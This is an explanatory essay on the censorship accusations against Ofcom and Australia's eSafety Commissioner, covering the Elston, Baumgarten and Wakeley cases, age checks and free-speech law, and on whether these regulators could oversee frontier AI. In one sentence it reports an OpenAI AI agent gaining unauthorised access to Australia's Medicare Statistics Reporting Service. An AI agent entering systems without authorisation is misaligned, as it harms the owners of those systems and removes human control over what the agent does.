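# Censorship accusations against online safety regulators and their legitimacy as overseers of frontier AI

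## The two regulators and what overseeing frontier AI would require

Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator, and the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) is the Australian official responsible for online safety. Both are online safety regulators, which are public bodies that enforce internet services' duties on illegal or harmful material. Most of the large services they deal with belong to American companies. Some of those companies, along with US officials and free-speech groups, call much of the regulators' work censorship.

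Several of the same companies also build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and governments are now deciding who should supervise it. Ofcom and eSafety are natural candidates because they already hold legal powers over these firms. The question is how far the censorship charge holds, and whether it leaves them, or any foreign regulator, politically unfit to oversee frontier AI. Even if the charge is wrong, a regulator that acted lawfully and for good reasons could still lose the trust it would need for the new job.

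### Who the regulators are

The UK Parliament created Ofcom with the Office of Communications Act 2002. At the end of 2003, Ofcom took over from five bodies that had regulated television, radio, telecoms and the airwaves. It now regulates post and online services as well. According to Ofcom's *Annual reports and plans*, the Online Safety Act 2023 brought the biggest expansion of its powers in twenty years.

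Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair and the other non-executive members of its board. They can also set strategic priorities for online safety, but Ofcom makes the decisions about particular companies. Ofcom answers to Parliament. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) went before the House of Commons under the 2002 Act, and before the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Ofcom recovers the cost of its online safety work from large providers, and may not collect more than that cost, under a scheme whose first charging year is 2026/27. Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window* puts the proposed threshold at £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue, with an exemption for providers that earn less than £10 million in the UK. It gives the likely charge as 0.02% to 0.03% of qualifying revenue, so a company with £100 billion of such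 revenue would owe £20 million to £30 million a year. Ofcom's *Section 400 licence fees and penalties accounts 2024/25* show that, before the scheme began, Ofcom paid for its preparations partly out of what broadcasters, phone companies and others pay to use the airwaves.

Australia's office is younger and much smaller. It began in 2015 with a narrow brief, the cyberbullying of children. Evans calls it the world's first government agency devoted to online safety in *Particle 101*. Its main law is now the Online Safety Act 2021, which strengthened the 2015 framework, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). Parliament has since added a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which eSafety also enforces.

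The commissioner is one person, appointed by the communications minister for up to five years at a time. She is legally an independent office holder, but the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, supplies her staff (ACMA, 2026). The two bodies share an annual report, which ACMA (2025) describes as a primary means of accountability to Parliament. Taxpayers fund the office. Women's Agenda's *‘Outragement’* (2026) puts its budget at close to A$50 million and compares this with the US$2.4 trillion combined valuation of the five companies the office was then investigating over the under-16s rule.

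Julie Inman Grant has been Australia's eSafety commissioner for ten years, after 22 in the technology industry, and is about to leave the post. McConvey (2026) reported in October, in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*, that a committee might replace the single commissioner. Its members would then share the decisions now made in the commissioner's name.

### Removal notices and systems duties

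Both countries' laws give the regulator a content mandate, meaning a legal power over what users may post, see or reach. The regulator can apply this power to single posts or to how a whole service works, and whether "censorship" is the right word depends a good deal on which it does.

If someone posts a faked nude picture of a woman in Perth on a social network, she can complain to eSafety. The commissioner can then send the network a removal notice, an order to take down that picture, normally within 24 hours. Removal notices are an old tool, and the newest Australian legislation keeps them. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists removal notices for fake nudes, cyberbullying and the abuse of adults, along with notices that require the deletion of links.

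If the woman lived in Leeds, Ofcom could not settle her complaint. Its annual report for 2025/26 states that it has no power to resolve individual complaints about online safety. British law instead places a systems duty on the network, which must assess how likely its service is to spread such pictures and take steps to reduce the risk, without waiting for an order about any one of them. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. One measure is comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of pictures already known to be illegal. Ofcom looks at whether the network has a working system, but the network decides what happens to the picture.

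Ofcom sets out the steps it recommends to providers in codes of practice. The lawyer Graham Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, points out that the Act requires these codes to be clear and detailed enough for providers to know what to do. He also warns against thinking only of social media giants. The government estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that four in five of the 25,000 British ones had fewer than ten employees. Wikipedia and volunteer-run forums are also in scope.

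The two regulators' tools are becoming more alike. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 obliges companies to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of notification and to stop people uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). This duty applies to a particular item, although no regulator has to order the removal. Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, puts a general duty on services to provide a safe online environment. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the Act supersedes the existing industry codes and requires annual risk assessments. eSafety will therefore have both its removal notices and a systems duty much like Ofcom's.

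The UK Act caps fines at £18 million or 10% of a provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers cut off a service that will not comply. For intimate images, the 2026 legislation also exposes individuals to criminal liability if a company ignores an Ofcom decision, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

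Under Australia's industry codes, the maximum penalty has been A$49.5 million, for breaching a direction to comply. The government proposed a maximum of A$109 million for breaching the new duty, but the Greens, whose Senate votes it needed, secured a maximum of 5% of global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). For a company with US$100 billion in revenue, the new maximum is US$5 billion, about 150 times the old one. Users will also be able to sue platforms directly, which *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) describes as a way to obtain compensation without relying on the regulator.

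### Which AI services the laws already reach

Britain's Online Safety Act covers services on which people share material with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography, but it does not yet cover AI services as such. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is covered if it is one of these services or part of one. To fall outside the Act, a chatbot must meet three conditions: people interact only with it and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. An assistant that searches the live web seems to fail the second condition, so the Act probably covers much of what the big chatbots now do. An AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or lover, can fall entirely outside the Act if it meets all three conditions.

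Whether Ofcom can investigate an AI tool depends more on how the tool is offered than on the risk it poses. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that Ofcom could investigate a platform over sexualised images that users had made with its chatbot because the chatbot was part of the platform. Ofcom might not have been able to investigate the same chatbot on its own website. Once a user posts an AI-generated image on a social network, though, the Act treats it like any other post, whichever program produced it.

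Ministers can now close the gap. In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to bring chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini under the Act, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, as Hashim reported in *UK to Regulate AI Chatbots Under Online Safety Act* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act followed in April. It lets ministers extend the rules on AI-generated illegal content by secondary legislation (regulations made under an existing Act). In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to use this power. In November Smith still described covering AI services in their own right as a plan. Wiggin explains that the Crime and Policing Act also makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

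Australia regulated AI services sooner, through its industry codes. Since March 2026, these codes have required generative AI systems, including companion chatbots, to keep children away from unsuitable material, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* reported that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot need built-in safeguards against sexual or self-harm conversations but not age checks, while chatbots that advertise sexual conversation must verify users' ages. An AI companion must either block sexually explicit output for children or check ages, and eSafety says it must also offer crisis and mental health information.

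The Digital Duty of Care Act names AI chatbots among the services that must meet its minimum standards. The lower house accepted an amendment from the independent MP Kate Chaney on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The amendment does not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The Act also gives eSafety power to remove nudification apps. So by late 2026 eSafety has wider legal powers over consumer AI than Ofcom, but only a fraction of Ofcom's resources.

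### What frontier AI oversight involves

All of these rules concern what an AI product shows or does to the person using it. Frontier AI oversight is public supervision of the most capable models themselves, and it takes in five tasks:

- Access: evaluators have to be able to use a model before release, often in a version without its usual safeguards, and sometimes to study its inner workings.
- Testing: somebody has to find out what the model can do, for instance whether it can break into computer networks or help a novice make a pathogen, and how it behaves when it works unattended.
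- Incident reports: developers must tell the authority promptly when a system causes harm or comes close.
- Security: developers must guard the model against theft and keep it from getting into systems where it has no business.
- Power to halt: the authority can delay a release or have a model withdrawn.

Most of these appear in the plan that the Australian government announced in November 2026, although it would give them to a new regulator. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists security controls during development and deployment, third-party evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports and regular disclosure of each company's safety framework. The list does not include a power to halt a model's release. Without that power, an authority that found a model dangerous could publish its findings or punish the company, but the company could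 still release the model.

The argument for giving such work to Ofcom or eSafety starts from their existing powers. Both can demand information from a company under threat of penalty. In October 2025, eSafety sent AI companion firms legal notices asking how they protected children, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failure to comply. Both agencies already work with risk assessments, which are also central to Australia's frontier plan. A legislature could extend these powers faster than it could build a new institution. eSafety (2025) argued in a September submission that governments should deal with AI under existing frameworks, provided that regulators get the tools and expertise they need.

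Ofcom also employs engineers, investigators and litigators, and its telecoms work has given it some experience of security as well as content. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the owner of X all run services covered by online safety law and also develop advanced models. The agencies know these companies' lawyers and have seen how they answer awkward questions. They have known Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main business is AI, for less time.

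It is less clear how much of this would transfer to frontier AI. In the OpenAI incident that prompted the Australian plan, an AI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without authorisation in June 2026. Nobody had posted anything and no user had seen harmful material, so a removal notice or a duty to protect users would have been little help. Nor would either help much with a model that a company is still testing internally. Ofcom's closest equivalent to a power to halt is a court order that cuts off a service, which works only within Britain and only once the service exists.

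eSafety's own head, Inman Grant, acknowledges a gap in testing. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that in November 2026 she called for online safety regulators to gain the technical skill and legal power to examine AI systems independently, because company assurances do not show whether safeguards work. Ofcom in particular has difficulty acting quickly. It told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that Smith quotes, that it must consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and hear companies out before it decides, and that these duties slow it down. The duties also protect companies and their users from arbitrary decisions, so a government could not simply remove them to help Ofcom keep up with new models.

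## What counts as censorship, and which decisions fit the charge

People who call Ofcom or eSafety a censor mean at least four different things. Evidence for one of these charges often doesn't support another, so it helps to ask what would prove each.

| Kind of censorship | What happens | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered removal | A public body orders a platform to take down speech that is lawful to post | The order, plus a finding that the speech was lawful or lay outside the body's power |
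| Over-removal | A legal duty leads companies to delete or hide lawful material that no official asked them to touch | A count of wrongly removed posts in a fair sample, compared with the rate before the duty or in a country without it |
| Age barriers | Adults cannot reach lawful material unless they prove their age | The number of adults who fail or refuse the check, and the amount of gated material that the law never required anyone to gate |
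| Informal pressure | An official with no power to order a removal asks for one anyway | The message, plus good reason to think that the platform would otherwise have left the post up |

Hardly anyone calls the removal of child abuse images censorship, though it is also state control of content. The dispute is over lawful speech, but *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a paper on the EU's rules for reporting illegal posts, notes that even experts struggle to tell illegal posts from harmful but lawful ones.

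### The order against Chris Elston's post

Elston is a Canadian activist who argues in public, often wearing a billboard, that nobody is born in the wrong body. On 28 February 2024 he shared a Daily Mail article on X about Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man whom the World Health Organization had appointed to a panel on transgender health. Elston called Cook a woman and wrote that people who belonged in psychiatric wards were writing guidelines for other people who belonged there.

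Cook complained to eSafety, and on 22 March one of the commissioner's officers sent X a removal notice. X then geo-blocked the post in Australia. The officer reasoned that Elston had deliberately misgendered Cook and treated his identity as an illness. The officer also reasoned that Elston, with about 395,000 followers, probably knew how widely the post would spread and what harm that would do.

Australia's Online Safety Act allows such a notice only if a post meets two tests. An ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that the poster probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult. An ordinary reasonable person in the target's position would also have to find the post menacing, harassing or offensive. Serious harm includes serious distress, but ordinary grief, fear or anger is not enough.

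Elston and X both challenged the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which decides such matters afresh on whatever evidence the parties bring. In the tribunal's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2025), dated 1 July 2025, Deputy President O'Donovan agreed that the post was offensive but did not accept that Elston had intended serious harm. Elston had not heard of Cook before he read the article. He refers to all transgender people by their birth sex, and one of his aims was to make the WHO reconsider the appointment. He tagged the WHO's account but did not include Cook's name or account in the text, and nothing suggested that he wanted Cook to see the post or his followers to hound him. O'Donovan had no doubt that Elston was indifferent to whether he hurt Cook, but the section requires intention, so the tribunal set the notice aside. Without that requirement, O'Donovan wrote,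 the section would provide a "broadly available censorship tool".

This is a clear case of ordered removal, because a public body compelled a company to hide a political opinion when the law did not allow it to. But the officer had little evidence beyond the complaint, the article and the posts Cook had complained about. O'Donovan accepted that someone who saw only the post might well have concluded that Elston meant to cause serious harm. The tribunal read the Act as allowing quick first decisions on limited evidence because people can challenge them later. However, this correction took more than 15 months, a long time for a comment on a news story. eSafety told OUTinPerth, a Perth news site, that nobody had previously asked the tribunal to review a finding that a post met the criteria.

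The censorship charge applies to notices that eSafety issues correctly as well as to its mistake. In its explanation of the bill, which the tribunal quotes, the government says that the adult-abuse provisions do not prohibit anyone from posting such material and only require platforms to take it down after a complaint. A correct notice can therefore require a platform to remove something its author was free to post. Instead of denying that the power restricts lawful speech, a defender has to argue that deliberate, serious cruelty to a named person justifies the restriction, and many people would agree.

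### Celine Baumgarten and the "complaint alert"

Formal notices of this kind are rare. According to evidence recorded in the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), eSafety issued three or four removal notices over adult abuse in the year before February 2025. It also sends platforms a few hundred informal "complaint alerts" about such material each year. Anyone affected by a notice can ask the tribunal to review it, but eSafety's position was that alerts could not be reviewed this way.

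Baumgarten, who had joined a campaign group called Gays Against Groomers, posted a video on X in late May 2024. It criticised a Melbourne primary school teacher, whom she named, for organising a "Queer Club" for pupils. An eSafety officer reviewed the resulting complaint and concluded that the post probably was not cyber-abuse under the Online Safety Act. The officer still filled in X's online form for legal requests and gave section 7 of the Act, which defines cyber-abuse, as the legal basis. The text she pasted in suggested that the post might break X's own rules. X hid the post from Australians within an hour and 13 minutes. Instagram, where Baumgarten had also posted it, left it up.

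An eSafety witness agreed that staff had wanted the post gone, had concluded that they could not legally force its removal, and had used the alert to get the same result. He also described the commissioner as partly an advocate for people who complain.

Baumgarten asked for a review, and eSafety replied that there was no decision to review, because it had only made a request. In February 2025 the tribunal found that, whatever the officer intended, the message as X received it amounted to a removal notice, and that X hid the post because of it. eSafety accepted that if the message was a notice, it could not stand, because the post had never met the statutory test. It challenged the tribunal's jurisdiction on appeal, and the full Federal Court dismissed the appeal on 18 February 2026.

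In *The Government is not the same as us*, Boughey (2026) explains that calling a request "informal" did not settle the matter, because people obey an official's request for the state authority it carries, whether or not a law stands behind it. X's quick compliance is good evidence of this. Its owner, Elon Musk, has repeatedly attacked eSafety, and Boughey doubts that X would have complied had it thought it had a choice. Parliament had set a high threshold for removing posts about adults, and in her view staff should not be able to strike a different balance through informal requests.

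eSafety defends informal notifications as a key tool for regulators and police, which gets help to complainants quickly and spares companies paperwork. One of the three judges, Justice Horan, was inclined to think that the commissioner may make requests without immediate legal consequences. The other two left the question open. eSafety has since changed its template to make clear that a platform need not do anything, and it publishes the number of informal requests each year.

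Senator Sarah Henderson went further than the rulings in *Albanese Government must investigate misuse of eSafety Commissioner's powers*, writing that the commissioner had arguably misled X by making the alert look like a statutory notice. The tribunal found that the alert in effect told X that it had to act, but accepted that eSafety had not intended to issue a removal notice. Even without deceit, the alert was informal pressure, because an official sought the removal of a post that she had no power to remove, and the platform complied. The new template addresses the confusion about legal force, but a user whose video is removed after an informal request probably still has no right to a review.

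It is not known how many of the other alerts led platforms to remove lawful posts. Some will have concerned threats or private addresses that any platform would want to take down. But the practice was routine, which makes this case more troubling than Elston's, where eSafety at least used a power that came with a right of review.

### Over-removal under the British Act

Neither case has a close British counterpart, because Ofcom does not order the removal of individual lawful posts. Its nearest power, as Ofcom describes it, is to issue notices about illegal terrorism and child sexual abuse content. The main charge in Britain is that the Online Safety Act makes companies remove content themselves.

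On 1 August 2025, a week after the Online Safety Act's child protection duties took effect, X accused lawmakers of "a conscientious decision to increase censorship", according to Channels TV's *UK defends new online safety law after X criticism* (2025). PPC Land's *X criticizes UK Online Safety Act as regulatory overreach threatens free speech* reports that X said it had worked hard to comply, but that the timetable was too tight and the threat of fines encouraged "over-censorship". X also objected to a police team that watches social media for signs of unrest and to a voluntary code of conduct that the Home Office had helped to introduce, neither of which Ofcom runs.

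The government called the claim that the Act compromises free speech "demonstrably false". It pointed out that the same law requires platforms to protect expression, and that platforms risk a heavy fine if they fail in this duty or in their safety duties, as The Star's *UK government defends laws after X claims it threatens free speech* (2025) reported.

X is a regulated company with money at stake. Four civil liberties groups made a more careful case that December, before MPs debated a petition for repeal with more than 550,000 signatures. They were Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch, Index on Censorship and the American Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Open Rights Group's *Joint Briefing* traces over-removal to the Act's design, which makes deleting a post safer for a company than leaving it up. A company that leaves harmful material up risks a large fine. It may remove any post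 it reasonably suspects is illegal, and no independent body will tell the user afterwards whether it was.

The groups also argue that the Act leaves Ofcom to define content harmful to children, which is only partly right. The Act lists the categories, including pornography, the promotion of suicide, bullying and serious violence, and Ofcom's guidance fills in the detail. Some of that detail is odd. The briefing notes that depictions of serious violence to imaginary creatures count as harmful to anyone under 18, though a 15-year-old may watch the same thing in *The Witcher*.

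Defenders overstate their case too. In *The press and the Online Safety Act, part two*, Petley (2025) answers an American claim that the Act makes platforms censor "so-called disinformation and hate speech" by saying that it never mentions hate speech and contains virtually nothing against disinformation. Yet the Act requires platforms to protect children from content that incites hatred against people of a particular race or religion, which is much of what people mean by hate speech.

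Firm numbers on over-removal are scarce. The best-known evidence comes from the BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks*. In the first week of the new duties, reporters looked at X and Reddit without verifying their age. They could not open a video of a man in Gaza searching rubble for his family, though it showed no bodies. X had also restricted footage of a drone exploding in mid-air over Ukraine, Goya's painting of Saturn eating his son, and an MP's speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. Reddit had put a 48,000-member group on the Ukraine war behind an age check.

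These are examples, and the BBC could not tell how many such posts the companies had restricted. The restrictions applied to people who had not proved their age, so they show over-blocking, which is milder than deletion. But the practice itself is hardly in dispute. Petley (2025), who supports the Act, accepts in *The press and the Online Safety Act, part one* that it happened. So does Ofcom, which was concerned that "over moderation" was keeping harmless material from children and planned to raise it with the companies, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*.

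It is harder to say who is to blame. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told the BBC that companies might be over-blocking on purpose to undermine the Act, though she also thought they might improve with practice. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute pointed to cuts to moderation teams at X and Meta. X lifted the restriction on the Gaza video once the BBC asked about it, which is as consistent with carelessness as with sabotage. Either way, X made the error, but without the duty it would have had no reason to restrict the video in Britain.

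The problem is starker for small forums, because closing a site removes all its lawful conversation. Open Rights Group's Blocked project keeps a list, *Online Safety Act*, of sites that have shut or blocked British visitors and whose operators blame the law. It has 15 entries, all from March 2025, when the duties on illegal content took effect. They include a hamster owners' forum, a message board for the town of Charlbury, a group for separated fathers, and a computing forum with about 310,000 registered users. Attenborough (2025), in *Hamster forum and local residents’ websites shut down by new internet laws*, published by the Free Speech Union, put the number in the dozens.

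The list is a collection of reports, and it is partly out of date. It still says a London cycling forum is shutting down, though according to the four groups' own briefing the forum continued under new management. Fifteen is also a tiny fraction of the estimated 25,000 British providers in scope. But a volunteer who quietly gives up a forum has no reason to tell a campaign about it, so the true figure could be much higher. The list does show that some harmless communities lost their sites because of the law without Ofcom taking any action against them, which is a real loss of speech whether or not anyone intended it.

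### Age checks and the adults who meet them

The government said the Act requires age checks only for the most serious risks to children, such as pornography and material on suicide and self-harm. Some services go beyond this legal minimum. The Critic's *The perverse outcomes of the Online Safety Act*, which Big Brother Watch republished, lists Reddit groups on home brewing, cider and the music on Heart Radio that now require an age check. The joint briefing adds literature on Substack and sexual health advice. Ofcom's code gives companies some reason to do more than the Act requires, because it also recommends checks where a service allows other kinds of harmful content, such as violence or bullying.

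Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. On five social networks that ask for proof of age only when a user tries to open restricted material, between 2% and 5% of active British users completed a check in any month. That low figure could mean that few adults are asked for a check, or equally that many are asked and turn back, since Ofcom counted only completed checks.

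Other figures give only a rough idea of how many people turn back at an age check. Up to 37% of X's users and 59% of Reddit's browse without logging in, according to company data cited by the BBC, and those people now see what a child would see. Many pornography sites lost a large share of their traffic after they introduced checks, while some sites without checks gained traffic. The missing visitors included children, whom the law was meant to keep out, and adults who gave up, went elsewhere or used a VPN (software that disguises a user's location). Ofcom's *Proving age to access online pornography* (2026) describes a survey that the regulator commissioned on what stops people completing a check.

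Adults have sound reasons to refuse age checks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the available methods, lists the loss of privacy and anonymity among the most important side effects. A breach at the chat service Discord exposed identity documents of up to 70,000 users. Having to show a passport first may stop someone from reading about an illness, or about a government they fear.

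"Censorship" is a poor fit for this, because the material stays up and an adult can reach it in a minute or two. But it does burden adults, and that burden will probably grow. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from some social networks, under rules due to take effect in spring 2027. Those networks will then need to know which of their users are over 16, whatever those users want to read. Nineteen organisations, including the four behind the briefing, had already signed Open Rights Group's *UK joint statement against age gates* (2026) in May.

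### The complaint that Ofcom does too little

Most of Ofcom's enforcement has little to do with political opinion. Ofcom's *Online Safety in 2025* (2025) lists its priorities for 2026 as age checks, protections for children, child sexual abuse, terrorism and illegal hate, the safety of women and girls, and clearer oversight of risk. Of these, illegal hate comes closest to political argument. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) includes an investigation into two image boards over intimate images and child abuse material, and another into X over images made with its chatbot Grok. In September 2026 Ofcom opened a programme on adult and instant messaging services. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and that several were adopting fingerprint matching for intimate images.

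Child safety campaigners think this is too little, too late. Smith describes supporters of the Act who call its enforcement a paper tiger and Ofcom too risk-averse. The Children's Commissioner for England told a Lords committee that Ofcom's children's code read like a technical document for companies. *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), from the British suicide-prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation, draws on Ofcom's own review of the companies' first risk assessments. Two-thirds of the platforms had not named anyone responsible for making the assessments robust, and one major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it considered.

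Ofcom's surveys give the campaigners some support. In spring 2025, before the child protection duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks. At the end of the year, 73% did. Both figures rely on children's memories, and the second covers only the first months of the new rules. On a differently worded question, about inappropriate content that had upset them, the share fell from 29% to 24%. Still, it is hard to see a large benefit so far. Ofcom's enforcement also has limited reach. When critics objected to its handling of a suicide forum, Ofcom replied that the site had blocked British users and that it had no powers left to use, though it acknowledged that people with VPNs could still get in.

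Complaints that too much and too little content is removed can both be true, even of the same platform, so attacks from both sides don't show that a regulator has the balance about right. A crude filter can hide a war video that merely looks violent and miss a hateful post in coded language. Slaughter and May's summary reports both Ofcom's concern about over-moderation and evidence that illegal hate speech and terrorist content persist on social media. Under a systems duty, the company chooses the filter, so Ofcom gets the blame for both kinds of error. Heavier fines for harmful material would please the campaigners but make over-removal worse, unless companies also expected a penalty for taking down too much.

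The two complaints count against one version of the charge, that Ofcom is eager to silence people. If it were, people who want more material removed would be unlikely to complain so often that it is too timid.

### Three bodies of free-speech law

Part of the dispute is legal, because the United States, Britain and Australia protect speech differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. American courts normally presume that a law restricting speech because of its content is invalid, unless the government can show that the law serves a compelling need and is narrowly drawn. The amendment does not protect a few categories of speech, such as true threats, incitement to imminent violence and child sexual abuse material.

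Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Ofcom, protects expression but allows restrictions for listed purposes, including protecting health and other people's rights. The state must show that the law is clear enough for people to foresee its effect and that the restriction is proportionate to its aim. Australia has no national bill of rights, but its High Court has held that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication because it provides for elected government. This freedom limits what Parliament may enact but gives nobody a personal right to speak. A law that burdens political communication is valid if it serves a legitimate purpose by suitable and necessary means and its benefit justifies the burden.

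Elston's post shows why the difference matters. The tribunal ruled for him because he had not intended serious harm, so Australian law would have allowed the order if he had. An American court would probably have rejected the order either way. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), a jury had found protesters liable for the emotional distress of a soldier's father after they picketed near the soldier's funeral with hateful signs, but the US Supreme Court protected them because the signs addressed matters of public concern. The Australian statute itself therefore looks like censorship to an American lawyer, while an Australian lawyer would say that eSafety misapplied a reasonable law and the tribunal corrected the mistake.

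American and European law differ less on over-removal. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because fear of punishment would lead them to remove lawful books too. European law recognises the same danger. Smith argues that users' Article 10 rights apply whenever a platform acts against their posts to meet its duties under the Act, so users should also be able to foresee what the rules require. But European judges tolerate a greater risk of over-removal. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Estonia to hold a news site liable for clearly unlawful comments that it had been slow to remove.

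American law also permits more age checks than the rhetoric suggests. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. American law is less likely to permit checks for violent material, since the Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Britain's rule for pornography might therefore survive in America, but its rules on violence probably would not.

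American and Australian judges come closest to each other on informal pressure, though on different legal grounds. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but wrote to distributors about the ones it found objectionable. Police often visited the distributors afterwards. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court restated that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress speech but may not coerce it. In Australia, Baumgarten raised the implied freedom of political communication in her application, but she won on the narrower ground that the tribunal could review what eSafety had done. Australian judges have yet to decide how far persuasion may go.

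## Whether a national regulator may act on websites and users abroad

Most of the services that Ofcom and eSafety deal with operate from other countries, so both regulators depend on extraterritorial reach, which means applying a country's law to people, companies or servers outside it. This makes the differences between American, British and Australian speech law matter more than they would if each country's rules bound only companies at home. It also adds a second complaint to the censorship charge, because someone could think Britain's rules fair for British companies and still deny that they bind an American one.

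The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that international law lets countries regulate a great deal of conduct abroad, because trade, information and crime regularly cross borders. International law is much stricter about enforcement on foreign soil. Parliament may pass a law about a website run by a company in Delaware, but Ofcom's staff may not enter the company's office there and take its files.

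### Three kinds of reach

Regulators can protect local users of a foreign site, make a foreign company answer questions, or try to remove material for everyone in the world. These powers have very different effects on people outside the country.

A national regulator affects people abroad least when it requires services to protect only local users. Ofcom's *Protecting people in the UK from illegal online content* (2025) states that the Online Safety Act only requires services to protect people in the UK. The law firm RPC reads Ofcom's 2026 decision against the American message board 4chan the same way. Its *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) says that a global platform whose usual controls fall short needs separate controls for Britain. A user in Ohio should then notice no difference. This suits a company that can afford a British version of its service. But a volunteer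 who runs a single version of a forum has to change it for everyone or block users in Britain, so some of the burden can still fall on foreigners.

Demands for information intrude more on a company, but they don't change what its users see. Under section 204 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can require documents held outside the UK and summon people who live abroad for interview. Police forces make similar demands. *Investigative Jurisdiction* (Shurson, 2025) describes how states increasingly impose investigative measures on companies that hold data in other countries.

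Australia's courts have upheld one such demand. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a notice asking what it was doing about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp in March, two weeks before the answers were due, and X argued that it had no duty to answer a notice addressed to a company that no longer existed. Wheelahan (2024), in *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner*, ruled against X. The full Federal Court rejected every ground of X's appeal and ordered it to pay costs, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*. The notice did not restrict users' speech, but it required the company to report on its practices to a foreign regulator under threat of a penalty.

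Worldwide removal raises the strongest objection, because people in other countries lose material that their own law lets them see. They did not elect the official who makes the decision, and they have little chance of challenging it. Criddle argues in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* that the right to self-determination entitles each national community to choose the laws that govern it within its territory. On that view, Britain may set rules for what happens in Britain, but an Australian official may not set them for Canada. There is also a practical danger that if one government may delete a post for the whole world, so may every other, and people everywhere would see only what the strictest government allowed.

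### The Wakeley case

eSafety tried to secure worldwide removal in 2024. On the evening of 15 April, a lone attacker repeatedly stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel as he gave a sermon at a church in Wakeley, in Sydney. A video of the attack, about 11 seconds long, spread on social media. The Federal Court judgment by Kennett (2024), *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, notes that the knife is not clearly visible but that the distress of witnesses is audible.

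eSafety emailed X the same day, and a representative told it to use the company's form for legal requests. Staff did so on 16 April, received ticket numbers and heard nothing more. Later that day an officer issued a removal notice for 65 posts. The notice did not rest on the adult-abuse power that eSafety had used against Elston's post but on a rule about material so violent or offensive that Australia's film classifiers would probably refuse to classify it. It required X to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure the removal of the posts.

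Meta and Reddit had removed copies of the video from their platforms altogether, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicant's submissions*. X agreed only to geo-block the 65 posts, hiding them from users in Australia. Geo-blocking usually works by checking a visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and its approximate location. A VPN hides that address, so Australians using one could still watch the video. eSafety therefore asked the court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

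The urgent first hearing, on 22 April, was rather one-sided because X's barrister had only just received the papers and had no formal instructions. Justice Kennett granted a temporary injunction requiring X to cover the posts within 24 hours with a notice that no user anywhere could click through. On 24 April he extended it to 10 May so that X could prepare its evidence.

Free-speech groups had by then taken up the case. The Federal Court of Australia's file for *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) lists an application to intervene from two American groups, EFF and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and an affidavit from the bishop, filed by X. After a full hearing on 10 May, Kennett kept the injunction in place over the weekend, and on Monday 13 May he refused to extend it again.

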